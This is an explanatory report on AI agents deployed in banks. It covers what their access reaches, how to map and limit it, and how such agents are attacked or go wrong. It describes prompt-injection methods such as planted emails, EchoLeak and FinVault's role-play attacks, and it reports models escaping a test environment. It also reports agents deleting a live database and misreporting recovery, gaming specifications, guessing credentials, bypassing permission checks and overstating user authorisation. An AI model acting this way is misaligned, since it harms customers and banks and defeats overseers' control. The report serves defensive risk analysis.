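# AI agents inside banks: what they can reach in messaging, code and financial systems, and how to limit the damage

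## What bank AI agents are and why their access is being cut back

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop until it finishes a task. A language model on its own only takes in and produces text, so engineers turn it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are functions it can call to search a mailbox, run code or release a payment. Banks now run agents on their own systems to answer customers, write software, investigate suspicious transactions and draft loan paperwork. In the second half of 2026, several large and mid-sized US banks began to limit what these agents can reach.

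Banks' own agents are different from customers' personal agents, which log in from outside the bank with a username and password the customer has given them. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (October 2026) describes the trouble banks have with personal agents.

### How an agent works

An AI agent picks its steps while it runs, whereas an ordinary banking program follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. Suppose a bank has an agent for payment enquiries, and a business customer writes to ask why a supplier has not received a transfer.

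1. A program around the model sends it the customer's message, the bank's standing instructions and a description of each tool it may use.
2. The model writes out a request, which consists of the name of a tool and the values to put into it. Here it might ask to look up the payment by its reference number.
3. The program makes the call. The payments database returns a record, which shows that the transfer is on hold because the account name did not match.
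4. The program adds that record to everything the model has read so far and sends the whole text back.
5. The model picks again. It might search a mailbox for the customer's original instruction, compare the names and then draft a reply.
6. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer in place of another request, or when the program reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

The model only writes requests, and ordinary software opens the database and carries them out. This matters for security because the software can reject a request. A bank can put a checkpoint, called a policy gateway, outside the model to allow or reject each tool call by fixed rules, regardless of any reasons the model gives for the call.

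A bank can't fully predict an agent's behavior from its code. The same enquiry might take three tool calls on Monday and nine on Tuesday, because Tuesday's search turned up a colleague's email that changed what the model did next. Past behavior is therefore a poor guide to what an agent could do, and anyone who wants to know has to look at its tools and logins.

### What access adds

A connector is the software that links an agent to an outside system, such as the bank's email, code repository or customer records. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that saves engineers from building each link from scratch. The outside system requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, to prove who is calling. A database will normally answer a request that comes with a valid credential, even if the agent is doing somebody else's work rather than the bank's,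 because the credential doesn't show what the request is for.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in something the agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. This can work because the bank's instructions, the customer's message and every tool result all reach the model as text, and the model cannot reliably tell a command from a quotation. For example, an attacker might send an email telling the agent to attach last month's payment records to its reply. If the agent complies, it uses a valid credential on a system it is allowed to use, quite possibly without triggering an alarm. An agent can also go wrong without an attacker, by misreading its task or pursuing it in ways nobody intended.

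Security engineers call the possible damage the blast radius, meaning everything a compromised or misbehaving agent could read, change or spend before someone stops it. This depends mostly on the agent's access rather than its official purpose. If the payment-enquiries agent can search every mailbox in the bank instead of one shared inbox, it can read the mergers team's mail. That access creates a gap in the information barrier, the legal and technical separation that keeps confidential deal information from staff who trade or advise others. An agent that can look up transfers can leak their details, and if it can also prepare and release them, it can bypass maker-checker, the banking rule that one person prepares a transaction and another approves it.

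Two computer security practices that long predate language models address this problem. Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires, and only until the task is done. For a payment enquiry, that might be one customer's records until the enquiry closes. Segmentation means dividing networks and environments so that a failure in one part can't spread freely to others, which helps when an agent has been given too much access. Both also make agents less useful. An agent that can't see the mailbox, for example, can't find the original instruction, so a member of staff has to find it by hand.

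### What banks use agents for, and how widely

Some bank AI agents do work close to that of junior staff. National Mortgage News' *Anthropic launches bank-friendly AI agents, vendor alliances* describes ten agents from the AI company Anthropic for financial tasks. Their tasks include writing credit memos (documents that make the case for a loan) and pitchbooks (presentations meant to win a client's business), underwriting loans, and doing know-your-customer work (checking who a bank's customers are).

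The fullest figures come from *The State of Cloud and AI for Financial Services 2026* (2026), a survey report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud and AI security. Of the respondents, 62% said their organization uses AI agents, 27% said it does not, and 11% did not know. Among organizations with agents, the most common use was customer service (63%), followed by cybersecurity and IT operations (47%), tools that help employees with coding, writing and analysis (46%), back-office automation (44%), and fraud detection and money-laundering checks (41%). Fewer used them for credit underwriting (22%) or trading and investment management (20%). Banks seem to have adopted agents first for work that involves a lot of reading, and more slowly for work that commits their money.

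The 62% is a share of survey respondents, not of banks. The survey drew 340 responses between January 15 and March 1, 2026, and several respondents may work for the same firm. Only 37% came from banks and credit unions. The rest worked for fintech companies, insurers, investment managers, cloud providers and regulators. The survey also counted simple task-oriented bots as agents, along with more capable autonomous systems, so some respondents who said yes may have nothing like the loop described above. Cloud Security Alliance ran the survey for Anjuna, a company that sells software for controlling agents. The figure could also be too low, because the answers are nine months old in a field that moves quickly, and the people who did not know may well work somewhere that has agents. It is good evidence that agents are common in finance, but only weak evidence of how common. The News International's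 *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026) says that all of the largest US banks deploy agents, in areas that include wealth management and payments.

Organizations differ in how much they let these agents do without a person. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 7% of the organizations using agents leave every decision to humans, and 55% let agents perform tasks under active human oversight. Another 33% let them act independently in low-risk situations within set limits, and the remaining 5% let them operate independently even for critical actions. If all 340 people had answered both questions, that 5% would be about ten people.

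The same respondents picked their three greatest security risks in using AI. Sixty-one percent chose leakage of sensitive data, 33% chose excessive permissions or weak authorization for agents and tools, and 19% chose prompt injection or jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its restrictions). According to the report, this suggests that people in finance worry more about ordinary use than about attacks. That may be right, but the categories overlap, because prompt injection is one way data leaks and how much leaks depends on the permissions.

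### Why banks are tightening the limits

In July 2026, news broke that experimental OpenAI models had left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers. Crosman (2026), in *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers*, reported that the intrusion did not directly affect the financial industry, but presented it as a warning to banks that were deploying agents. Bankers might take it that way because the OpenAI models reached systems that nobody had meant them to reach, and a bank's agent can already log in to several of the bank's systems when it starts work.

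Several banks set up internal teams to examine their own systems, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 23, 2026). The report relies on unnamed banking and industry sources, with the number varying by measure.

| What banks are doing to their own agents, as Reuters reported it | Unnamed sources |
|---|---|
| Limiting what agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems, and getting better at spotting and stopping harmful activity | Four |
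| Separating agents more firmly from other technology, tightening access restrictions, and bringing agents into existing identity and access management | Two |
| Restricting agents' credentials and the activities and systems open to them, and isolating test environments from live ones | Two |
| Limiting how long agents can keep working, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, and preparing backup plans in case an agent has to go offline | One |

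Banks already use identity and access management to give each employee a login, decide what it opens and withdraw it when the person leaves. Bringing agents into that system means treating them somewhat like staff, a comparison made in The News International's longer summary of the Reuters report. Most of the other measures limit the damage an agent can do. Fewer credentials and firmer separation reduce what it can reach, and a time limit reduces how much it can do before someone notices. Keeping records out of its reach preserves the evidence of what it did, which an agent able to edit its own log could destroy.

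Banks are also reviewing their kill switches, which cut off an agent's credentials, connections and running processes at once. Banks need backup plans to go with them, because a bank that has given loan processing or fraud detection to an agent must keep that work going while the agent is off.

The Hugging Face incident probably sped up a change that had already begun. In June, a month before the incident became public, The Daily Record (2026) reported that US supervisors were asking banks whether their AI tools could access data beyond authorized limits. The News International adds that some of the access controls existed before the incident, and that banks have since tested, reinforced or extended them. A single Reuters source described a stronger reaction, a chilling effect on banks' adoption of the newest models.

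The banks may be overreacting. The News International states that no bank has so far suffered an incident of this kind, and the models that escaped were experimental ones under test, very different from an agent that answers payment enquiries. But banks can't be sure they would notice such an incident. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 20% of respondents reported a known AI-related security incident and another 21% were unsure whether one had occurred. Nearly a third of participants skipped the question. The survey counted incidents involving any kind of AI, and the report's only example didn't involve an agent: staff at a financial firm put customer records into a public chatbot to reconcile them. The survey therefore doesn't contradict the claim that no bank has had an incident like Hugging Face's, but it suggests that a fair number of firms might not know if they had.

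Testing before launch can only partly close that gap. The News International quotes Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, as saying that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. The loop makes this plausible, because a live agent will eventually read an email or a database record unlike anything its testers tried and choose its next call based on it. A limit on access still holds in that case if it is enforced outside the model.

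It is harder to establish how far banks have got with such limits, but two sources outside the Reuters report suggest there is a lot left to do. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, JPMorgan Chase wrote that many practices for governing agents are still at an early stage and that the industry does not yet apply them uniformly. The information company Wolters Kluwer surveyed 230 US banking professionals in the first half of 2026, and 34% picked kill-switch protocols as the area of AI risk where their bank was least prepared. American Banker reported the survey under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, which overstates the result. The 72% includes the 38% who picked regulatory reporting of AI failures, and a bank can be least prepared in an area and still have something in place.

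## Listing what an agent can reach

A bank has to know what an agent can reach before it can limit that access, and the list of tools in the agent's settings shows only part of it. A tool that searches a chat channel, for instance, also gives the agent any password that someone pasted there. So for each system the agent can log in to, the bank needs to work out what the agent could read, what it could change, and what other systems it could reach as a result.

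Suppose the payment-enquiries agent handles 400 enquiries a day. It reads customers' questions in one shared mailbox and replies from the same address. It also reads one chat channel, where payments staff discuss difficult cases. It can query 2 million customer records, and it keeps the scripts for its daily reports in a code repository. The agent can also release held payments, which average $5,000 each, and the payment system accepts up to 60 releases an hour from it. About 8 releases a day are genuine, meaning that a real enquiry led to them and the payment was in order.

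The agent's normal work uses very little of this access. It releases 8 genuine payments a day, worth about $40,000 in total, but it could release 60 an hour, worth $300,000, if enough payments were waiting. If each enquiry concerns one customer, the agent needs at most 400 records a day, or 0.02% of those it can query.

### Messaging and email

The administrator who connects an agent to the bank's messages decides whether it can see one mailbox, everything one employee can read, or the whole organization's mail. The connection may also cover files. Microsoft states that its Copilot assistant and agents can access mailboxes and documents in SharePoint and OneDrive, its file-sharing services. Administrators can easily grant too much access, because a broad setting saves them from changing permissions each time the agent needs another folder. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption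 of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the examples of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings rather than just those of the person asking, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

Messages contain a lot of information that never reaches a formal record, such as a colleague's guess about which client is in trouble. The ability to send messages also matters, because people act on email from a bank's address. An agent that can't release a payment may still be able to write to an employee who can. In the example, replies go to people outside the bank, so data can also leave through the mailbox.

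Access to messages can also give an agent access to other systems. Many websites send password-reset links to the email address on file, so anyone who can read the mailbox may be able to take over the account. Staff also paste passwords into chats and support tickets, often while fixing something in a hurry. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells software for finding exposed credentials, reports that 28% of the internal incidents it recorded in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack (chat), Jira (task tracking) and Confluence (shared documents). Another 68% occurred only in code, and 4% in both. GitGuardian rated 56.7% of the incidents outside code as critical, compared with 43.7% of those in code. A bank that searches only its code repositories for exposed passwords could therefore miss more than a quarter of them, and those would tend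 to be more serious.

HashiCorp, which sells software for storing credentials, describes how intruders get into a chat tool by phishing, find a message with a token or link that leads to a repository or build system, and use the credentials there to reach databases and live services. An agent that can search the chat tool already has the access that these intruders get by phishing.

### Coding environments

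A coding agent needs a token for the code repository and somewhere to run what it writes, which may be an isolated test machine or a programmer's own computer. On a programmer's computer, it can often use everything the programmer has logged in to. The source code itself is sensitive because it may show the thresholds at which the bank flags a transaction as suspicious. It also contains many credentials. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of internal repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones, and explains that programmers are less careful when they think nobody outside will look.

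The machines that run code hold credentials too. In the Shai-Hulud 2 attack, malicious software packages collected passwords and keys from thousands of computers, and GitGuardian analyzed the data taken from 6,943 of them. It found 33,185 different credentials, of which at least 3,760 still worked. Each working credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine, so deleting one copy would not have helped much. Of the machines analyzed, 59% belonged to build pipelines rather than to individual programmers.

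A build pipeline is software that automatically tests changed code and installs it on live systems, using its own credentials. An agent that can change the code can therefore make the pipeline run commands with those credentials, unless a person has to approve the change first. This applies even to the example agent's report scripts. If a pipeline runs them every night with a login to a reporting database, the agent can edit a script to run any query that login allows.

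Most pipelines also depend on a package server. Programmers build software largely from ready-made packages, and large companies often keep copies on one shared server so that other machines don't have to fetch them from the internet. Many teams download from that server, so anyone who could replace a package on it might change software all over the bank. The server usually has an outside connection, which makes it a possible way out of an otherwise isolated environment. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face exploited a server of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that they used a previously unknown flaw in JFrog's Artifactory, which JFrog has since fixed.

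Connecting an agent can expose more credentials. Setup guides for MCP connectors often tell programmers to put a password or key in a configuration file, which programmers then save in a repository with the rest of their code. GitGuardian found 24,008 different credentials in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked. More than 64% of the credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026, often because replacing a password means finding every program that uses it.

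GitGuardian has an interest in making the problem look large, and its figures cover companies in general. Banks may well be more careful with their own repositories, but they also depend on how careful their suppliers are. GitGuardian reports that in October 2025 a criminal group took data from 28,000 repositories belonging to the consulting arm of the software company Red Hat. The stolen data included customers' database credentials and network details, and Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase were among the affected organizations.

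### Datasets

A bank can give an agent a tool that takes one account number and returns that customer's record, or a database login that lets it write its own queries. Both let the agent look up a customer, but with the login it could also copy all 2 million records in a few calls. The example agent has a database login.

A thief can use customer records to impersonate customers, because the records contain the birth dates, addresses and recent transactions that call centers use to check who is calling. Letting the agent give only summaries of the records doesn't fully protect them. As *Differential Privacy in Generative AI Agents* (2026) points out, someone who chooses questions carefully can infer sensitive details from an agent's answers, even if the agent never discloses the record. Suppose an agent will give only average balances. The average for a firm's 12 employees is $10,000, and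 the average without the finance director is $9,000. The totals are $120,000 and $99,000, so the finance director has $21,000.

Write access to a database lets an agent change the bank's records and the actions that depend on them. If an agent changes a supplier's account number in a table, the next routine payment may go to the wrong account even though the agent never used a payment tool. *Banks Face a Growing AI Risk at the Database Layer* (Underhill, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at Liquibase that agents with valid credentials could quietly alter records, table structures and the rules that govern transactions. Liquibase sells software for managing database changes, and its warning describes a possible risk, not an actual case at a bank. The basic point is still sound, and a bank should count write access to a payments table as access to payments.

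### Payments and other workflows

A payment tool's name can be misleading. EFR's *Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), a paper from a group of European banks and insurers, describes someone manipulating a customer-service agent into using its "refund tool" to send a large sum to an outside account. This would work only if the tool let the agent choose the amount and the account, which would make it a transfer tool. To know what an agent can do, the bank has to check what values each tool accepts.

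Suppose the example agent's release tool accepts only the reference number of a held payment. The agent then can't create a payment or change where the money goes, so a thief could profit only from a payment already in the queue. But a thief's payments are likely to be there, because banks hold some payments on suspicion of fraud.

Read access to the queue is also sensitive. The reason for a hold may show that the bank suspects a customer of money laundering, which banks generally must not reveal to the customer. Even without an attacker, an agent could reveal this suspicion by answering "why is my payment late?" in too much detail.

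Other workflows may not handle money directly but can still trigger something that does. An agent might mark an alert as resolved or a document as complete, and other software or agents might treat that as permission to continue. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The company using it reviews its permissions only at setup. Over time, other agents come to trust whatever it does, so its influence grows even though nobody has given it new credentials.

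### Access inherited from an employee

An agent can work under its own account or on behalf of an employee. When it works on behalf of an employee, it can open whatever the employee can, including files the employee should never have been able to open. Microsoft states that Copilot only shows people company data that they already have permission to view. This restricts what Copilot can reveal, but it doesn't protect files whose permissions are too broad.

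In many organizations, file permissions are too broad, and nobody has noticed because the files took effort to find. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* gives the example of a SharePoint site with sensitive personnel documents shared with "Everyone except external users". An employee would have had to come across the site to read them, but an agent searches everything the employee can open, so a question about pay might bring up the documents immediately. Microsoft calls such oversharing the largest data security risk in deploying Copilot.

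Large groups make these mistakes worse, and Microsoft calls such groups "the hidden multiplier of oversharing". If an administrator adds a group of 3,000 people to a folder meant for 30, an agent working for any of the 3,000 can read it. Reducing one agent's access would still leave the folder open to agents working for the other 2,999, so the bank needs to correct the folder's permissions. Microsoft has a commercial reason to blame its customers' settings rather than its own product, but the same thing would happen with any company's agent that searches on an employee's behalf.

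An agent can also end up with more access than the employee has. George, in *Why AI agents are becoming a control problem for banks*, warns that MCP connectors can bypass the permissions a bank has set for its users. This can happen when a connector logs in to a database with its own powerful account. The database then checks the connector's permissions, and the employee's permissions apply only if the connector checks them itself. George runs a company that sells a platform for controlling this kind of access, but a bank can easily test whether the warning applies. It can ask the agent, on behalf of a junior employee, for a record that the employee can't open.

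Microsoft argues that connectors from other AI companies create a further risk even when they act on behalf of a signed-in user, because they can bypass the bank's policies and move SharePoint data outside its environment. Microsoft sells a competing product, so a bank should test this claim on its own connectors before relying on it.

### What combined records reveal

Permissions apply to one file or table at a time, but an agent can combine several and learn something that none of them contains. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy research, calls this "composition". It uses "inference" for cases where a single answer is enough to work out the hidden fact.

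*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested how easily an attacker can discover sensitive facts by combining data that reveals little on its own. In one scenario, one agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match customer numbers to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. Their combined data shows that a man named John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart. An attacking agent questioned the defending agents across 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive fact to discover and some with a harmless one. When the defending agents only reasoned step by step about each question, the attacker discovered the sensitive fact more than 60% of the time.

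That figure is probably close to a worst case, because the researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for which questions to ask, and the data was artificial. When they told the defending agents to consider what the questioner might be piecing together, the agents blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive attempts, but the success rate for harmless requests fell from 65% or more to between 53% and 62%. A bank's agent that can query all three tables could make the connection even without an attacker, while answering an ordinary question.

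In a bank, the hidden fact might be a takeover. Suppose a manufacturing company emails the shared mailbox to ask why its payment to a law firm is on hold. Its customer record shows that last week it opened an escrow account, which holds money until a deal goes through. In the chat channel, someone mentions that the company's usual banker is in Tulsa and asks who is covering. If the company's main competitor has its head office in Tulsa, the agent has enough to guess that one is buying the other. The agent has permission to read all of this and never opens the mergers team's files. An information barrier that only protects those files would not stop the agent from including the guess in a summary for a colleague who trades the companies' shares.

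Actions combine in a similar way. JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026) notes that an agent can cause unintended outcomes by combining actions, even when it is authorized to take each one. The example agent is allowed to look up customers and reply to emails, but if it includes one customer's record in a reply to another, it has leaked that record.

A bank can't check every combination of systems. Five systems give 26 combinations of two or more, and 20 give more than a million. It is more practical to start from the facts the bank must protect, such as the name of a takeover target, and ask which ordinary records would reveal each one.

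### Drawing the access map

An access map is a diagram with systems as points and credentials as links between them. The bank can draw it as follows.

1. Draw a point for the agent and one for every system it can log in to. Draw a link for each credential, and label it with what the agent can do there.
2. Search each of those systems for credentials that the agent could find. Look also for anything it could change that another system would run or act on, such as a script. Draw a link to every further system that these open.
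3. Do the same for the new systems until no more turn up.
4. Check whether each link works. A stolen password is useful only if it is still valid and the network lets the agent connect. If nobody can check a link, assume that it works.

On the map, a direct link from the agent to a system means the bank has granted it access. The agent's reachable systems are all those it could get to through any number of links. The map should also include other agents, because the Australian Signals Directorate warns that if one agent fully trusts another, a compromise of the second can affect the first. The bank also needs to look for connectors that its security team doesn't know about. George suggests that signs of these include MCP servers outside the bank's main platform, unusual volumes of automated queries, and a drop in traffic through the usual applications.

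Suppose the bank does this for the example agent and finds two problems. A colleague pasted the password for the reporting database into the chat channel during an outage in March, and the password still works. The build pipeline runs the agent's report scripts every night with a login to the same database, and the pipeline can also upload packages to the shared package server.

| System | What the bank granted | What the work needs each day | What else it opens |
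|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox | Read and reply | 400 enquiries | A way to send data outside the bank |
| Chat channel | Read | Messages about current cases | Reporting database, through the pasted password |
| Customer records | Query all 2 million | About 400 records | No further system found |
| Code repository | Read and change report scripts | The daily reports | Build pipeline, and through it the reporting database and package server |
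| Payment release | Release held payments averaging $5,000, up to 60 an hour | About 8 releases, or $40,000 | A way to send up to $300,000 an hour out of the bank |

The bank gave the agent access to five systems, but it can reach eight. The reporting database is on the list twice because the agent has two routes to it. Deleting the chat message that contains the password would not be enough, since someone may have copied it, so the bank has to change the password. Even then, the agent could get into the database through the pipeline by editing a report script. Keeping passwords beyond agents' reach, one of the measures that Reuters reported, would close only the chat route. The list also goes out of date quickly, because anyone in the channel can open a new route by pasting another password.

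## How an agent with access is attacked or goes wrong

An agent's access can cause harm in three ways. An attacker can plant instructions in something the agent reads, or take over the software and credentials that connect it to the bank's systems. The agent can also misuse its access while trying to finish a task, with no attacker involved. All three have happened outside banking, and the example agent is vulnerable to each.

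### Planted instructions

The example agent reads mail from anyone who writes to the shared mailbox, so an attacker needs only an email account to put text in front of the model. Text can also reach the model in less obvious ways. A customer can attach a document. The sender of a payment writes its reference line, which the agent sees when it looks the payment up. A colleague might paste a customer's message into the chat channel. Even a comment in the code repository can carry an instruction, since the model reads it as text although it has no effect when the code runs.

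*LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent security, uses the term "instruction boundary collapse" for a model's failure to keep commands apart from other text. In an agent, this failure can affect more than one answer. An instruction from an email read in step two is still in the model's context in step nine, when the agent decides whether to release a payment.

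Suppose an email asks about a late transfer and also contains a planted instruction to send back other customers' records. The agent looks up the customer, runs a second query for the other records and includes them in its reply. It has used only the mailbox and the customer database, as it does hundreds of times a day. A different instruction might tell it to release one of the attacker's payments that the bank is holding on suspicion of fraud.

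Researchers at the security firm Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used product, send company data to an outsider without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, named after the flaw, reports that the attack got past several safeguards, including Microsoft's filter for planted instructions. The attack depended on how much Copilot could read. According to *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, from the United Nations University (UNU), Copilot could read emails, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations. A stranger's email and the company's confidential files could therefore reach the model together.

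Aim Labs told Microsoft about EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, so Copilot stayed vulnerable for about four months after Microsoft learned of the problem. Microsoft says no attacker obtained sensitive user data, as Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that the attack was possible, but not that anyone lost data to it.

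The person using the agent may not notice anything wrong. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran a contest in which an attack counted only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in three weeks, and that 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. Gray Swan wrote the paper with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. With the example agent, a successful attack might produce a polite and accurate reply about the late transfer, along with a payment the user didn't request.

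Planted instructions can look ordinary. OpenAI writes in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception that con artists use on people. Such a message might look like a routine note from a supplier's accounts department. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would probably miss it, and an employee reading the same mailbox might too.

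### Compromised connectors, packages and tokens

An attacker who has an agent's credentials can use its access directly, without manipulating the model. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens from Drift, a chat agent that Salesloft sells for sales websites, to copy data from hundreds of companies. Those companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and Salesforce accepted the thieves' requests as if they came from Drift. Google's threat researchers found that the thieves then searched the stolen data for more credentials, such as passwords and cloud access keys. Salesloft later traced the theft to an intrusion into its code repositories that had begun months earlier.

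The theft depended on the access that each token carried. The thieves bypassed the chat agent, so a Salesloft customer could have written perfect instructions for it and still lost the data.

Suppose the same thing happens to the supplier of the example agent's database connector. A thief with the connector's token could query all 2 million customer records from another program, at any hour, if the bank's network accepted the connection. The agent's instructions wouldn't restrict the thief, and neither would a policy gateway that checks only calls from the agent. With the payment tool's token instead, the thief would still be limited by the payment system to 60 releases an hour, but those could total $300,000.

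An attacker who controls a connector can steal its token, and can also read or change everything that passes between the agent and the outside system. For example, the attacker can copy customer records, or change the reason for a payment hold before the agent sees it. Connectors also often supply the tool descriptions that the model reads at the start of a task, so an attacker could plant instructions there that a bank would miss if it screened only incoming email.

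Attackers can also get in through software packages. If one of the example agent's report scripts used a malicious package, that package would run with the build pipeline's login to the reporting database. The Shai-Hulud 2 packages collected credentials in a similar way.

There is less evidence from finance itself. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that trade and make payments, and identifies 12 ways a failure in one part of the system, such as a tool, can cause harm in another, such as the movement of money. It classes some of these as more speculative because few incidents or experiments directly support them. The study focuses on cryptocurrency and payments between machines. It gives banks a reason to check their connectors, but does not estimate how often those connectors will fail.

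### Harm without an attacker

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to stop making changes. It then told him, wrongly, that he couldn't restore the data. The agent could delete the database because it had write access to it while still developing the application. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones.

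A 2026 case did less damage but is closer to customer service. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) commented on an AI assistant that had changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user hadn't explicitly approved and the assistant couldn't undo. ASD calls this specification gaming, where an agent meets its stated goal through a shortcut that conflicts with what the user wanted. The assistant needed only enough access to change another customer's booking.

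The example agent could take similar shortcuts. If its instructions are to resolve as many enquiries as it can, the fastest way to deal with a question about a held payment is to release the payment, whether or not it should be released. Or suppose a report script fails because its login has expired. The agent searches the chat channel for help, finds the database password that a colleague pasted there in March, and uses it. The report comes out on time, but the agent has entered a system the bank never meant it to use.

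Training can encourage this kind of behavior. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that some training exercises accidentally rewarded the model for guessing credentials. The model then showed related behavior in exercises outside the training set. Anthropic says it removed the faulty exercises from later training runs.

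Anthropic also monitored the model's use inside the company. In rare cases, the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. In very rare cases, it launched further agents with their permission checks turned off. In all these cases, which made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model was trying to complete the user's task. At five outputs per enquiry, the example agent would produce 2,000 outputs a day, so a rate of 0.01% would mean one such case every five days. The true rate at a bank might be much lower or higher, because the work is different and monitoring catches only some of what happens.

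When a bank upgrades its model, it can get an agent that is more capable but also more likely to take unauthorized actions. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, reports from OpenAI's documentation that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions, including deleting infrastructure and moving credentials, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI attributed this to greater persistence, which also makes an agent useful on long tasks.

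A later model, GPT-6 Astra, did better on one measure. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that Sol exceeded its authorized target in 48% of cases, while Astra's score was 0%. But Socket, which sells security software, points out that in independent tests Astra attempted simulated attacks on the maintainers of open-source software and created fake identities. The 0% score evidently applies only to the situations in OpenAI's test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise says that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings.

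### FinVault's simulated workflows

*FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed test of agents in financial work. It uses 31 simulated workflows in areas such as lending, insurance, payments and money-laundering checks, each with a database the agent could change and rules it was supposed to follow. Drawing on real regulatory violations, the researchers defined 107 weaknesses, such as a way to get a fraudulent approval or to keep a violation out of the logs. They wrote eight attacks for each weakness, 856 in total, and added 107 harmless requests. They judged whether an attack had worked by what the agent did with its tools and the database, as well as by what it wrote.

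| Model | Successful attacks, all workflows | Successful attacks, payment workflows | Weaknesses that at least one of eight attacks exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 41.1% | 86.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 42.3% | 36.6% | 81.3% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 34.8% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 35.6% | 41.1% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 27.1% | 21.4% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 17.9% | 55.1% |
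| Gemini-Flash-Preview | 23.6% | 31.2% | 53.3% |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.5% | 8.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 7.4% | 6.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 6.7% | 8.9% | 26.2% |

The choice of model made a large difference, but no model was safe. Even with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 of the 112 attacks on payment workflows succeeded. Yang and colleagues suggest that the Claude models did better partly because they tended to ask for clarification of ambiguous requests instead of acting on them.

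Attacks that worked through meaning generally succeeded more often than technical tricks. On Qwen3-Max, giving the agent a role to play succeeded 64.5% of the time, compared with 41.1% for encoding the request to disguise it. This fits OpenAI's remark about social engineering. The evidence on gradual persuasion over several messages is less clear. In their discussion, Yang and colleagues cite a 64.5% success rate for it on Qwen3-Max, but their detailed results give 38.3%, tied for the lowest of the eight techniques on that model. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it was the most effective technique, at 14%.

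The researchers also tried three filters meant to detect attacks. The best, LLaMA Guard 4, caught 61% of attacks but also flagged 30% of harmless requests, which would be about 120 enquiries a day for the example agent. LLaMA Guard 3 flagged harmless requests more often than attacks.

FinVault's attacks came from the user talking to the agent, so the results are better evidence about manipulative customers than about EchoLeak-style emails. The test also counts every successful attack equally, whether the agent leaked one address or approved a fraudulent loan. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a model released in late 2026 would perform at a bank.

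AgentDojo, an older test from 2024, hid its attacks in material that the agent read. In its banking tasks, an agent did chores such as paying a bill from a simulated account, while planted text was meant to divert the money. When VentureBeat compared AI companies' published prompt-injection tests in mid-2026, Meta was still using AgentDojo's 97 tasks, which cover banking and other settings. VentureBeat found no published injection results from Google for its Gemini 3 models.

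### Injection rates in late 2026

Some newer models resist planted instructions far better. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for Fable 5.1 on 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan had selected from its contests because they worked on several models. A single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With the same number of attempts, attackers succeeded 4.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash (the best model from another company), and between 24% and 53% against most others.

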